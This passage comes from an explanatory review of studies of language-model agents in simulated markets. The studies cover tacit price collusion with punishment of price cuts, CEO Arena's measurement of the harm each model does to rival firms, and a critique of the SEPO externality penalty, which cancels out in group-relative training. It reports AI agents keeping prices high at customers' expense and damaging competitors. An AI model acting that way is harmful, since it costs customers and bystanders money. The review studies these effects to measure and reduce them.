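- a copy of itself, which was learning at the same time;
- a "tit-for-tat" rival, which started at the monopoly price and then copied the model's previous price;
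- a "cheating" rival, which charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the periods, unless the model had recently responded to a cut with a costly price war.

After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself for 100 periods. They then duplicated the running market, forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, and compared its rival's next price in the two markets. Both markets used the same random numbers, so apart from slight variation in the software, any difference came from the cut. A seller that only maximised its current profit would match 36 to 41 percent of such a cut. A response counted as punishment only if it was larger than that and the cut lost money.

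Tran and Yu report prices, profits and responses but not customers' losses. The last column of the table shows these losses per potential customer per period, compared with competition, as calculated from the demand formula.

| Training partner | Price when paired with a copy | Profit (competition = 1) | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | About 7.40 on average | 0.13 | None | Most of their surplus of 0.72 |
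| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | None | 0.03 |
| Tit-for-tat rival | 2.00 | 1.50 | None | 0.44 |
| Cheating rival (first run) | 2.00 | 1.49 | All | 0.44 |

The untrained model's prices were so high that few customers bought anything, and the sellers did badly too. Every kind of training in the table helped customers relative to that baseline, but training with the scripted rivals still left them 0.44 worse off than under competition, and the sellers gained only half that amount. At a price of 2.00, the profit index is 0.96, slightly lower than at the monopoly price, although customers lose more than they do at the monopoly price.

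After training with a copy of itself, the model charged its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, whatever its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73 but the model still added about 0.50, so it had learned a fixed number rather than how to set a price. High prices appeared only after training with rivals that Tran and Yu had programmed to start at the monopoly price, so the experiment gives little reason to expect high prices whenever two such models learn together.

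### The same price with and without enforcement

The last two rows of the table have the same price and almost the same profit, but the models behave differently when a rival cuts its price. The model trained with the tit-for-tat rival had learned not to cut its own price. It had never faced a rival that cut first, so it did not respond to one. In all three runs, a seller that cut its price by 10 percent made more money, so the price had stayed high only because neither seller tried a lower one.

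The model trained with the cheating rival had learned to match price cuts because matching was immediately profitable. When two copies of this model played each other, a 10 percent price cut was unprofitable because the other copy matched it, even though neither had been trained to maintain a cartel with the other.

The enforcement was weak. Seven of the nine training runs produced pairs that kept prices high, but a 10 percent price cut lost money in only four of those seven, and in two of the four the loss was small. In the first run, cuts of up to 5 percent paid even though the rival matched them, while a 20 percent cut lost money. In the two runs where prices did not stay high, the copies undercut each other until the price fell to cost or below, which left customers better off than under competition.

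No language model learned the price war without help, although it would have deterred the rival from cheating and recovered its cost. The models hardly ever tried it, responding to a price cut with a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities in each of the nine runs. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned to use it in all four runs, but mostly only in situations like those where they had forced it. Larger models might learn more, but untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often.

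In a second game, models traded an asset whose value they knew privately. Traders in a cartel would place smaller orders than competing traders, to avoid moving the price against themselves. After training with its own copies, Qwen3-0.6B earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. But it was ordering a quantity equal to the asset's value, and it did the same when it traded alone. In a market with half as much background trading, another run learned to do the same and earned only 0.30 times the competitive profit. Any cartel gains in this game would have come mainly from the market maker, the dealer who sets the price, rather than from ordinary traders.

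By the economists' definition, only the pairs that made cheating unprofitable were colluding. This matters for the remedy because the tit-for-tat-trained pair's price might not last, since a rival or new entrant that undercut it would keep its gain. An entrant that undercut the other pair would face matching cuts. But anyone who used the punishment test to decide whether customers needed protection would miss the tit-for-tat-trained pair, whose price costs customers just as much while it lasts.

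*Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion legally requires an agreement, so high prices set by autonomous algorithms that never communicate are generally lawful. The American cases so far have involved agreements between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote software to carry out the agreement. Neither pair of language models had made any agreement, so even the pricing of the pair that punished cheating would probably not count as collusion under the law.

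## Measuring effects on rivals by replacing one agent in a market

A company can hurt its rivals without collusion. If it cuts its prices or improves its products, it may take customers from every other company, and those companies may respond by cutting prices, advertising more or abandoning expensive projects. Tracing all these effects sale by sale would be impractical. CEO Arena, a simulated market that Yan and colleagues published in September 2026, instead runs the whole market once with an agent in charge of a company and once with a simple fixed policy in the agent's place, then compares every company's end results.

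### Nine line-ups

Eight companies, each run by a different language model, sell the same three products to three groups of customers for 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash, plus stock with a resale value of $16,000. Every seven days, the model can study its company's records and its rivals' public prices, then change its prices, stock orders, advertising, product development, customer service and capacity. About 690 potential purchases come up each day, and each customer picks one of the products on offer or buys nothing. A better offer from one company therefore lowers every rival's chance of a sale. A company whose cash falls below zero closes permanently.

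In eight further line-ups, a fixed policy called Rule takes over one of the companies. Rule keeps the starting prices, holds a modest stock and spends $175 a day on development, advertising, reliability and customer support, whatever its rivals do. Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups, including the original one of eight models, with three random seeds each, for a total of 27 markets. The seeds are numbers that fix chance events such as shifts in demand.

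Rule runs the same company as the model it replaces, with the same starting position. The other seven models also keep their companies, but they play the 500 days again from the start and can adapt to Rule.

Write $S_i(B)$ for company $i$'s score when model $B$ runs its own company, and $S_i(R)$ for the score when Rule runs that company instead. The private difference is what the model adds to the result of its own company:

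$$P_B = S_B(B) - S_B(R).$$

The directed externality of $B$ on a rival $A$ is the change in that rival's score:

$$\theta_{B \to A} = S_A(B) - S_A(R).$$

The market difference is the change in the total for all eight companies. Every company is either the agent's own or a rival's, so the pieces add up exactly:

$$M_B = \sum_i S_i(B) - \sum_i S_i(R) = P_B + \sum_{A \neq B} \theta_{B \to A}.$$

A market with three companies is enough to show the arithmetic:

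| Company | Score with Rule in the agent's seat | Score with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| First rival | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Second rival | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | +10 |

The private difference is 15, the directed externalities are −8 and +3, and the market difference is 10. A negative externality here means a rival lost.

A directed externality includes effects that reach the rival through other companies. If the agent provokes one rival into a price war that also hurts another, the second rival's loss counts as the agent's effect on it. An older measure, from Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), leaves such reactions out. It rewards each agent with the group's total minus the total recalculated with that agent's part set to a fixed value and everyone else's actions unchanged. This takes much less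 computation than running the market again, but it keeps a rival's price cut in place even if the agent's own price cut caused it.

### What the models did to each other

The table gives averages over the three seeds, in thousands of dollars. Rounding accounts for the small mismatches.

| Model | Own company | Seven rivals together | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
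| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Astra earned $116,360 more than Rule did in the same seat, and Astra's rivals together earned $350,330 more than they did against Rule. Sol earned $131,550 more than Rule, but its rivals earned $221,220 less. Someone comparing the two models only by how much more they earned than Rule would prefer Sol by about $15,000, although their effects on rivals differ by more than $570,000.

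The gains are relative to having Rule in the same seat. With all eight models in place, the companies together lost money under every seed, so Astra's +467 means a smaller loss. Only Astra, Sol and Qwen made money on average across the 27 markets, and Rule did better than the other five models.

Astra took business from its rivals, whose revenue was $436,890 lower than with Rule in Astra's seat, but they also spent $792,840 less. With Sol in the market, rivals lost $1,066,090 in revenue and spent only $882,240 less. Leftover stock accounts for the small remainder in both cases. Part of the saving is the cost of goods that rivals no longer needed to buy, and part is investment they didn't make. DeepSeek V4 Flash spent between $150,000 and $320,000 less on innovation when Astra was in the market and finished better off under all three seeds. Yan and colleagues can't establish that Astra caused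 this lower spending, and they offer it only as a hypothesis. If it did, Astra helped this rival partly by leading it to skip investments that would have been unprofitable.

The score can also count an agent as harming a rival that survived longer in its presence. At seed 11, DeepSeek V4 Pro's effect on Doubao is −$151,190, although Doubao went bankrupt on day 304 with Pro in the market and on day 110 when Rule replaced Pro. Nearly all of the difference in score comes from the large amount of unsold stock Doubao held when it closed in the run with Rule, which the score counts at resale value.

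### How much of this is luck?

Language models don't give the same answers each time, so two runs with the same seed can turn out very differently. Yan and colleagues therefore ran all nine line-ups twice more with seed 11. This gave five estimates in total for each of the 56 directed externalities (the effect of one model on one rival).

The average effect is larger than the standard deviation of the five estimates in only four of the 56 pairs: Astra helped both DeepSeek models, Sol hurt Sonnet, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hurt Doubao. Yan and colleagues describe this threshold as a rule for choosing which pairs to display, not as a test of significance. It would be a weak test, because about 9 percent of pairs would pass even if no model affected any rival, assuming the five estimates for each pair were independent and normally distributed around zero. That is about five of the 56 pairs, one more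 than passed. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the effect in any particular pair is real.

The total effect on all seven rivals is more informative for some models. The table adds up the directed externalities in each run, in thousands of dollars:

| Model | Seed 11 | Seed 11, first repeat | Seed 11, second repeat | Seed 29 | Seed 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +366 | −168 | +313 | +519 | +167 |
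| GPT-5.6 Sol | −333 | −347 | −320 | +197 | −528 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +394 | −91 | −99 | +385 | −379 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −1,018 | −455 | −399 | −113 | −424 |

Sol's effect on its rivals was almost the same in all three runs with seed 11, but it was positive with seed 29. Repeating a seed therefore shows how much the effect varies because of the models themselves, but not how much it varies with market conditions. Measuring that takes more seeds than the three used here. Astra's rivals gained in four of five runs. The size and direction of Qwen's effect are unclear.

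The evidence of harm is strongest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only one of the eight models whose total effect had the same sign in all five runs, though with eight models there is a fair chance that one would do this by luck. Pro also did worse than Rule for its own company, so harming rivals was not a sign of commercial success in this market.

Other simulated markets have similar problems. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) finds that much of the apparently strong benefit of imposing rules on AI traders depended on how the researchers had set up the agents. The most favourable results were also unstable from run to run.

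### A different reference policy

Besides Rule, Yan and colleagues tried a stand-in called No Action, which makes no new decisions. It keeps the starting prices, as Rule does, and continues to sell and restock, but it holds more stock than Rule and spends nothing on advertising, development or service. They ran it once in each seat, with seed 11.

Against Rule, averaged over the three runs with seed 11, Astra's effect on its rivals was +$170,340. Against No Action it was −$152,470. Both figures can be right because they answer different questions. Let $T(x)$ be the rivals' combined score when $x$ occupies Astra's seat. The two effects are $T(\text{Astra}) - T(\text{Rule})$ and $T(\text{Astra}) - T(\text{No Action})$, and subtracting the first from the second gives

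$$T(\text{Rule}) - T(\text{No Action}) = -152{,}470 - 170{,}340 = -322{,}810.$$

This comparison excludes Astra's own result. Rivals did best alongside No Action, a company that never changed its plans. They did $152,470 worse alongside Astra, and a further $170,340 worse alongside Rule, a company that advertised and improved its products every day. Similarly, a new café could take customers from its neighbours, but fewer than a large chain would have taken from the same premises.

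That explanation is plausible, because Rule earned between $99,000 and $145,000 more than No Action in all eight seats. But if Rule also reliably took more from its rivals, they should have done worse next to it in all eight seats, and they did so in only five. The difference ranged from $568,500 worse with Rule in Qwen's seat to $301,280 better with Rule in Doubao's. Some of this variation may depend on which seven models remained. The change of sign could also be due to chance, because Astra's total effect against Rule varied by more than $530,000 between runs with the same seed, and the No Action figure comes from a single replacement run.

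The total effect on rivals had the same sign under both policies for five of the eight models, and the effect on individual rivals had the same sign for 33 of the 56 pairs. Chance would produce about this much agreement, because both comparisons start from the same average of three runs with all eight models. If a rival happened to do well in those runs, both effects on it come out high. If it made no difference who sat in the seat, and every run was equally noisy, the signs would still agree about 61 percent of the time, which is about five models out of eight and 34 pairs out of 56.

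At least with this seed, the losses that Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro caused their rivals were similar in size, as well as the same in sign, whether the baseline was Rule or No Action. Sol's rivals lost $333,090 compared with Rule and $353,990 compared with No Action. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rivals lost $623,970 and $621,530, respectively.

Both policies fill the seat, so neither comparison shows what rivals would earn with one fewer competitor. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a stated default action, as the utility someone would have gained if the agent had taken that action. It also keeps harm and benefit separate so that they don't cancel. In the first run with seed 11, four of Astra's rivals gained a total of $498,230 compared with Rule, and the other three lost a total of $132,360. The combined figure of +$365,870 does not show those losses.

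### Cheaper products and untrained agents

The scores leave out customers, who gained from some of the competition between these companies. In the run with seed 29, Doubao cut its price for the most expensive product from $130 to $125 to match DeepSeek V4 Pro, saving each buyer $5. Yan and colleagues suggest that Doubao's habit of following Pro's prices reduced its profits.

The models had no training on this market. They were told to maximise their final score and kept written notes from week to week, but their weights never changed. The results therefore describe how general-purpose models behave when asked to make money. To measure the effect of training, a researcher would use the untrained model as the reference policy.

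### Melting Pot and its background players

An earlier test suite did use trained agents. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning in 21 simple video games for up to 16 players. They then tested the agents alongside "background" players, which were separately trained bots that the agents had never encountered. In one game, players pick apples that stop growing back once a patch is bare. If the agents being tested strip the patches, the bots have no apples to pick either.

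The main score in Melting Pot is the average return of the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues propose the background players' average return as a secondary measure, because a fall in it could reveal harm that doesn't affect the agents under test. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) keep it as a secondary measure in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a larger suite of more than 50 games. They note that the total return of all players can't serve as a general measure because it is always zero in zero-sum games.

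In the 2021 experiment, unlike in CEO Arena, Leibo and colleagues trained each of three learning algorithms in two versions, one rewarded for its own return and a "prosocial" one rewarded for the average return of all players. The background players earned more on average alongside the prosocial versions. The exceptions were mainly cooking and chemistry games that the prosocial agents had failed to learn. Since the two versions differ only in their reward, the difference in the background players' returns is an estimate of how much selfish training lowers other players' returns.

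The published figures don't show the size of that loss in points, because the researchers rescaled the returns so that the worst result in each test became 0 and the best became 1. If background players earn 18, 19 and 20 points next to three different agents, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Returns of 2, 11 and 20 would give the same scores. A score of 0 means that background players earned the least next to that agent, of those tested, but the gap between that result and the best one could be 2 points or 18.

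The average return can also rise without every player benefiting. In a game based on "chicken", where two players who both refuse to yield get the worst outcome, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this is because not every bot found a cooperative partner to exploit. They excluded zero-sum games from the analysis, reasoning that the agents' effect on the bots in those games is negative by definition.

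The bots react to what happens in the game but don't learn during the test. This makes the measurement steadier than in CEO Arena, where seven language models revise their plans every week, but it misses losses that appear only after others change their strategies.

### Interference

Statisticians have a general framework for "interference", in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Interference is normal in markets. An ordinary medical trial assumes that it does not occur, but *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect neighbours.

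Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, define two effects for an experiment with $n$ units. Let $w_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ receives the treatment and 0 if not, and let $Y_j$ be unit $j$'s outcome. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\tau_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_i(w_i = 1) - Y_i(w_i = 0)\,],$$

$$\tau_{\text{indirect}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_j(w_i = 1) - Y_j(w_i = 0)\,],$$

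where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the treatments that the other units happen to receive. If the treatment is having a language model run the company instead of Rule, the direct effect corresponds to the private difference and the indirect effect to the sum of the directed externalities.

Hu, Li and Wager prove that, when each unit receives the treatment independently at random, the two effects add up to the effect of making treatment slightly more likely for everyone. Suppose there are 100 shops, and any shop that adopts an AI agent gains 5 and costs the other 99 a total of 7. If each shop becomes one percentage point more likely to adopt, there is one more adopter on average and the shops together lose 2, even though each shop still has a reason to adopt. A trial that compared adopters with non-adopters in the same market would show a gain of about 5 and miss the loss, because both groups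 bear it.

The externalities in CEO Arena describe one model's effect in a market where models already run the other seven companies. Each of the eight companies can have either of two managers, which makes 256 possible line-ups, and CEO Arena runs nine of them. The effect could be quite different in a market where Rule ran most of the companies. In the terms of *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026), CEO Arena compares fixed situations and doesn't average over a policy for assigning treatments.

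Vaccine research offers a way to study wider adoption. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* describes an indirect effect that compares unvaccinated people in groups with different vaccination rates. A market study could similarly compare companies run by Rule in markets with two, four and six language models. This would show how businesses that don't use AI are affected as more of their competitors adopt it, which replacing one agent at a time can't show.

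In a real market, nobody can replay 500 days with a different competitor. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) shows that researchers can still estimate direct and indirect effects if companies or customers affect each other only through market prices. CEO Arena's companies also compete for customers' attention through advertising and gain sales when a rival runs out of stock, so prices would not capture all of their effects on each other.

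## Adding the cost to the training reward

A developer who can put a number on an agent's cost to others can also subtract that number from the agent's reward. SEPO does this with three costs at once. Arumugam and colleagues define the score of a policy $\pi$ as

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e\,e(\pi) - \lambda_c\,c(\pi) - \lambda_x\,x(\pi).$$

Here $u$ is the agent's average payoff. Exploitability, $e$, is the amount adversarial opponents earn above a fair benchmark, such as the payoff from mutual cooperation. Collusion risk, $c$, is how often the agent joins in harmful coordination when a partner invites it. Externality cost, $x$, is the joint waste in each game, such as the welfare shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma. Each $\lambda$ is a penalty weight, the amount of payoff deducted per unit of the term it multiplies.

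The weight on externality cost is 1.8 in every game except poker, where it is zero. The weight on exploitability ranges from 1.2 in the auction to 3 in the negotiations. The researchers rescale payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns about 3, to make the weights comparable across games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the cost is the fraction of the best total of 6 that the players lose, a weight of 1.8 subtracts 0.3 points from the agent's reward for each point of joint loss. An agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and lowers the total by 1, so it is still 1.7 points ahead after the penalty. In a single round, with the other penalties left out, the agent would stop defecting on a cooperator only at a weight above 12. But it would start cooperating with a defector at any weight above 2, because mutual defection causes the largest joint loss. Between 2 and 12, the agent would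 do best by choosing the opposite of its partner's move.

### Opponents and training stages

The agent plays against three pools of scripted opponents. Its payoff is measured against a training pool of mostly cooperative players, its exploitability against an exploit pool of hostile players, such as one that always defects, and its collusion risk against a collusive pool. Arumugam and colleagues say that no player should be in two pools, and call such overlap a bug that wipes out the safety signal. Their own list breaks this rule in the negotiation over ten units, where the player that always demands 8 is in both the training and exploit pools, and the player that always demands 5 is in both the training and collusive pools.

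The model first learns to imitate tens of thousands of moves by scripted players, each move paired with a short explanation generated from a template. In the prisoner's dilemma, a third of the demonstrations come from tit-for-tat and 27 percent from a player that always defects. The model then goes through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it plays each training opponent several times.

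### Why a shared penalty cancels

The second stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training language models. The model produces several rollouts, or complete plays, from the same starting point. If rollout $r$ earns a reward $R_r$, its advantage is

$$A_r = \frac{R_r - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout's moves more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

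Suppose every rollout in the group has the same total penalty $P$. Its reward is then $u_r - P$, the average reward is $\bar u - P$, and the difference between them is

$$(u_r - P) - (\bar u - P) = u_r - \bar u.$$

The penalty has disappeared. The standard deviation doesn't change either, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves their spread as it was.

Arumugam and colleagues know that a shared penalty cancels, and they argue that SEPO avoids the problem by calculating advantages separately for each round of the game. Their reasoning is that payoffs differ between rounds. But the average for round $t$ runs across rollouts, and all of them have the same $P$ in that round:

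$$(u_{t,r} - P) - (\bar u_t - P) = u_{t,r} - \bar u_t.$$

The penalty therefore cancels in every round. The paper says that SEPO calculates exploitability separately for each rollout, which would make at least that penalty vary. But in the paper's equations and step-by-step algorithm, SEPO calculates one penalty for each training opponent before the rollouts begin, and the text describes the three costs as "shared across rollouts for the same training opponent". As written, the externality term and the other two penalties give the agent no learning signal. The agent learns only from its payoff and a separate penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model.

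Playing a fresh side game for each rollout would not solve this. The costs would differ only by chance, since the same policy played all the side games. A rollout could get a low reward because of something that happened in a different game. This would add noise without training the agent to reduce the cost. The cost has to come from the rollout being scored.

An example with two rollouts shows the difference. The shared penalty is 1.8 times the average cost of 0.45, or 0.81.

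| | First rollout | Second rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 3 | 2 |
| Externality cost | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reward with the shared penalty | 2.19 | 1.19 |
| Difference from the group average | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Reward with each rollout's own penalty | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| Difference from the group average | −0.13 | +0.13 |

Training favours the rollout that costs others more when the penalty is shared, but the one that costs them less when the penalties are separate. The second result holds at any weight above about 1.43. The main text of the SEPO paper specifies two rollouts per opponent, although its list of settings specifies four. With two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into equal positive and negative advantages, so only the order of the rewards matters.

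Calculating advantages by round creates a new problem because each move gets credit only for its own round's payoff. If the agent defects against grim trigger in the first round, it earns 5 while a cooperating rollout earns 3, so the defection counts as a success. The losses from grim trigger's retaliation count against the agent's later moves. Even if the penalty varied between rollouts and rounds, harm that appeared a few rounds after its cause would count against the wrong move.

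### Costs that every rollout has in common

Measuring the cost in each rollout is necessary but not always enough. Suppose an agent sells the generator in every rollout, and the neighbour loses 8 every time. The rollouts differ only in price, so the agent learns to ask for a higher one. Some rollouts must end without a sale for the agent to be able to learn not to sell.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem, which Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If the payoff and the costs go into one reward, changing the weight on one cost changes the reward's standard deviation, and so changes how strongly every other term affects training. The researchers instead standardise the payoff and each cost separately before combining them. In a simple grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, this kept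 models closer to the limits the researchers had set, without reducing performance.

Standardising the costs hides how large the harm to others is. If the costs in the example were 0.11 and 0.10 instead of 0.8 and 0.1, they would still become +1 and −1. With a weight of 1.8 on the cost and 1 on the payoff, the agent would give up a whole unit of payoff to avoid 0.01 of cost.

Girgis and colleagues also replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts to enforce a limit on how often the agent may break a rule. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. A developer could require that at most 1 percent of an agent's deals harm a bystander, without first deciding how many units of payoff that harm is worth. But the limit applies only to how often the rule is broken, so a loss of 3 counts the same as a loss of 8.

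### What happened to the externality cost

If the externality term had no effect, the second stage would reduce the cost only where higher payoffs happened to go with less waste. The published results fit this prediction fairly well.

| Game | Model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.159 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 0.146 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
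| Auction | Gemma | 0.380 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.490 | 0.344 | 0.255 |
| Ten units | Qwen | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Books, hats and balls | Gemma | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Books, hats and balls | Qwen | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Gemma's cost in the ten-unit negotiation rose from 0.34 after imitation to 0.39 after reinforcement learning. Across the eight combinations of game and model, reinforcement learning raised the cost in five, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in two. Most of these changes are small, and Arumugam and colleagues give no margin of error for this measure. Imitation produced nearly all the clear reductions.

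Qwen's auction result is the exception, falling from 0.344 to 0.255. Training on payoff alone could explain this. Bidding 3 for an item worth 2 loses money, while the same bid for an item worth 4 can earn 1. An agent that learns to bid high only for the more valuable item therefore earns more and wastes less.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen's cost rose from 0.146 to 0.261 while its exploitability fell from 5.0 to 1.25. These changes may be connected, because an agent that stops cooperating with a constant defector becomes harder to exploit but raises the shortfall from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6. SEPO's penalties on cost and exploitability therefore conflict against this opponent, and the exploitability penalty has the larger weight.

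No experiment removes the externality term alone. Arumugam and colleagues compare untrained, imitation-trained and SEPO-trained models. They say that SEPO improves on training for payoff alone, but they report no run trained that way. Their one ablation, an experiment that changes a single part of the method, compares averaging by round with averaging over the whole game. Exploitability in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.312 when averaging by round and 0.33 when averaging over the whole game, a difference smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.02 on the 0.33 figure. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the externality penalty, which was the same size for every rollout in both versions.

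A researcher could test this directly by training the same model twice from the same random seed, once with a weight of 1.8 and once with a weight of zero. If the software follows the published algorithm, the two models should be identical apart from rounding errors. The test would take little computing time, since Gemma's reinforcement learning on the prisoner's dilemma took only about six hours on one graphics processor.

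### A safety score that doesn't add up

The SEPO paper's main result for each model is a safety score, the objective $J$ calculated after training. The paper doesn't report the collusion risk, but the other columns allow a partial check.

| Game and model | Payoff | Exploitability penalty | Externality penalty | Payoff minus both | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma untrained | 2.74 | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
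| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen untrained | 1.64 | 12.00 | 0.26 | −10.62 | −13.11 |
| Auction, Gemma untrained | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.68 | −0.35 | −2.05 |
| Auction, Gemma after both stages | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.90 |
| Auction, Qwen untrained | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.88 | −0.42 | −2.86 |
| Poker, Gemma after imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |

Calculating Gemma's prisoner's dilemma score from the columns gives almost exactly the reported value, which suggests that its collusion risk there was close to zero. In the auction, the reported scores are 1.15 to 2.44 lower than those calculated from the columns. Collusion risk has a weight of 1 in the auction, so if it is a rate between 0 and 1, it can't account for the whole difference. The score may use a different scale from the columns, but that wouldn't explain the nonzero score in poker. Payoff and exploitability are both zero there and the other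 two terms have zero weight, so the score must include something that the paper doesn't report.

The auction score is therefore poor evidence about externalities. Gemma's score rose by 1.15 over the two stages, but the fall in externality cost accounts for only 0.31 of that rise, and that entire fall came from imitation.

The paper's text and table also give conflicting results for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, including on whether imitation helped. In the text, exploitability is 0.625 at every stage, every safety score is negative, and imitation improves the score from −0.297 to −0.048. In the table, exploitability is 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703, every safety score is positive, and imitation lowers the score from 0.761 to 0.455.

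### Pigou's tax

Arumugam and colleagues call the externality term a Pigouvian correction, after Pigou's proposal to tax harmful activities. An example adapted from *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a tax works. An upstream firm sells its product at 10 per unit, and making $q$ units costs it $q^2/2$. Each unit also pollutes a river, which costs a downstream firm 4.

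| Upstream firm's output | Its profit | Downstream firm's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |

Without a tax, the upstream firm makes 10 units. A tax of 4 per unit leaves it a profit of 10 if it makes 10 units and 18 if it makes 6, so it cuts its output to 6, which is best for the two firms together. A fixed charge of 24 would leave it a profit of 26 at 10 units and 18 at 6, so it would keep making 10. SEPO's shared penalty is like the fixed charge because the agent can't reduce it by playing differently. The audit penalty of Parker and colleagues is closer to Pigou's per-unit tax because it depends on the harm that a particular advertisement does.

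The tax should equal the loss to other people, which is easy to confuse with other measures. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines the externality of an agent's action as the drop in everyone's total reward, including the agent's own, when the agent departs from the best joint plan. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player who defects on a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the tax would be 1. Defecting would still earn 4 after tax, more than the 3 from cooperating. A tax equal to the partner's loss of 3 would reduce the defector's payoff to 2, making cooperation the better choice.

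The training method in *LOPT* doesn't depend on this formula. Instead, a "tax planner" agent observes everyone's actions and learns by trial and error to set taxes and allowances that maximise the total reward. In one test with three players, one can leave a room and earn 10 only if the other two each give up 1 to pull a lever. Selfish agents failed completely, while agents with the planner quickly reached the best possible total of 8. In a five-player game where apples stop growing unless someone cleans up waste, the planner taxed agents that only picked apples and gave allowances to those that cleaned. But the planner needs to observe every player's reward, and it has no reason to tax harm to someone whose losses aren't part of the total.

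### Difference rewards

Instead of learning a tax, a developer can give the agent a reward that already includes its effect on everyone else. A difference reward is the group's total payoff minus what the total would have been without the agent:

$$D_A = G(\text{with the agent}) - G(\text{without the agent}).$$

If an agent would earn nothing when absent, its difference reward is $D_A = u_A - C$, where $u_A$ is its payoff and $C$ is its externality cost, meaning its cost to all the others compared with its absence. The difference reward therefore penalizes the externality cost with a weight of exactly 1, provided payoff and cost are in the same units.

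The reward in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, which holds other agents' actions fixed, is of this kind. It is called the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, which is the group's total minus any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own move. Since the agent can't change the subtracted amount, it can raise its reward only by raising the total. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) states this property for networks of routers. Rewarding every agent with the group's total would have the same property, but in a large group each agent would learn slowly because other agents' actions would obscure its own effect on the total. Subtracting what the total would be without the agent removes much of that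 noise.

In the generator sale, suppose the neighbour loses 3 and there would be no sale without the agent. The difference reward is then 3 at any price between 4 and 10, so the agent has a good reason to sell but no reason to ask for 9 instead of 7. The owner might therefore prefer a different agent. If the reward is instead the agent's own gain minus the neighbour's loss, it equals the price minus 7. The agent then bargains for a high price but refuses to sell below 7, although a sale at any price would raise the total.

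In group-relative training, the baseline doesn't affect what the agent learns, as long as it is the same for every rollout. Others' earnings under the baseline are then a constant and cancel just as SEPO's penalty does, but their actual earnings still matter because they differ between rollouts. Developers therefore must choose a baseline carefully when they report how much harm an agent does, but for this kind of training they only need to record what everyone else actually earned.

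*The Trace Is the State* (2026) finds a similar effect in teams of language models. Valuing an agent by deleting it from the team can shift the credit for all its possible messages at a given point by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), some developers of such teams already use a related method, measuring each model's contribution by comparing the result with one in which its turn is left out. This divides credit among models working towards a shared goal, but a developer concerned with third parties would have to add the outsiders' payoffs to the total.

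### Bargaining with the harmed party

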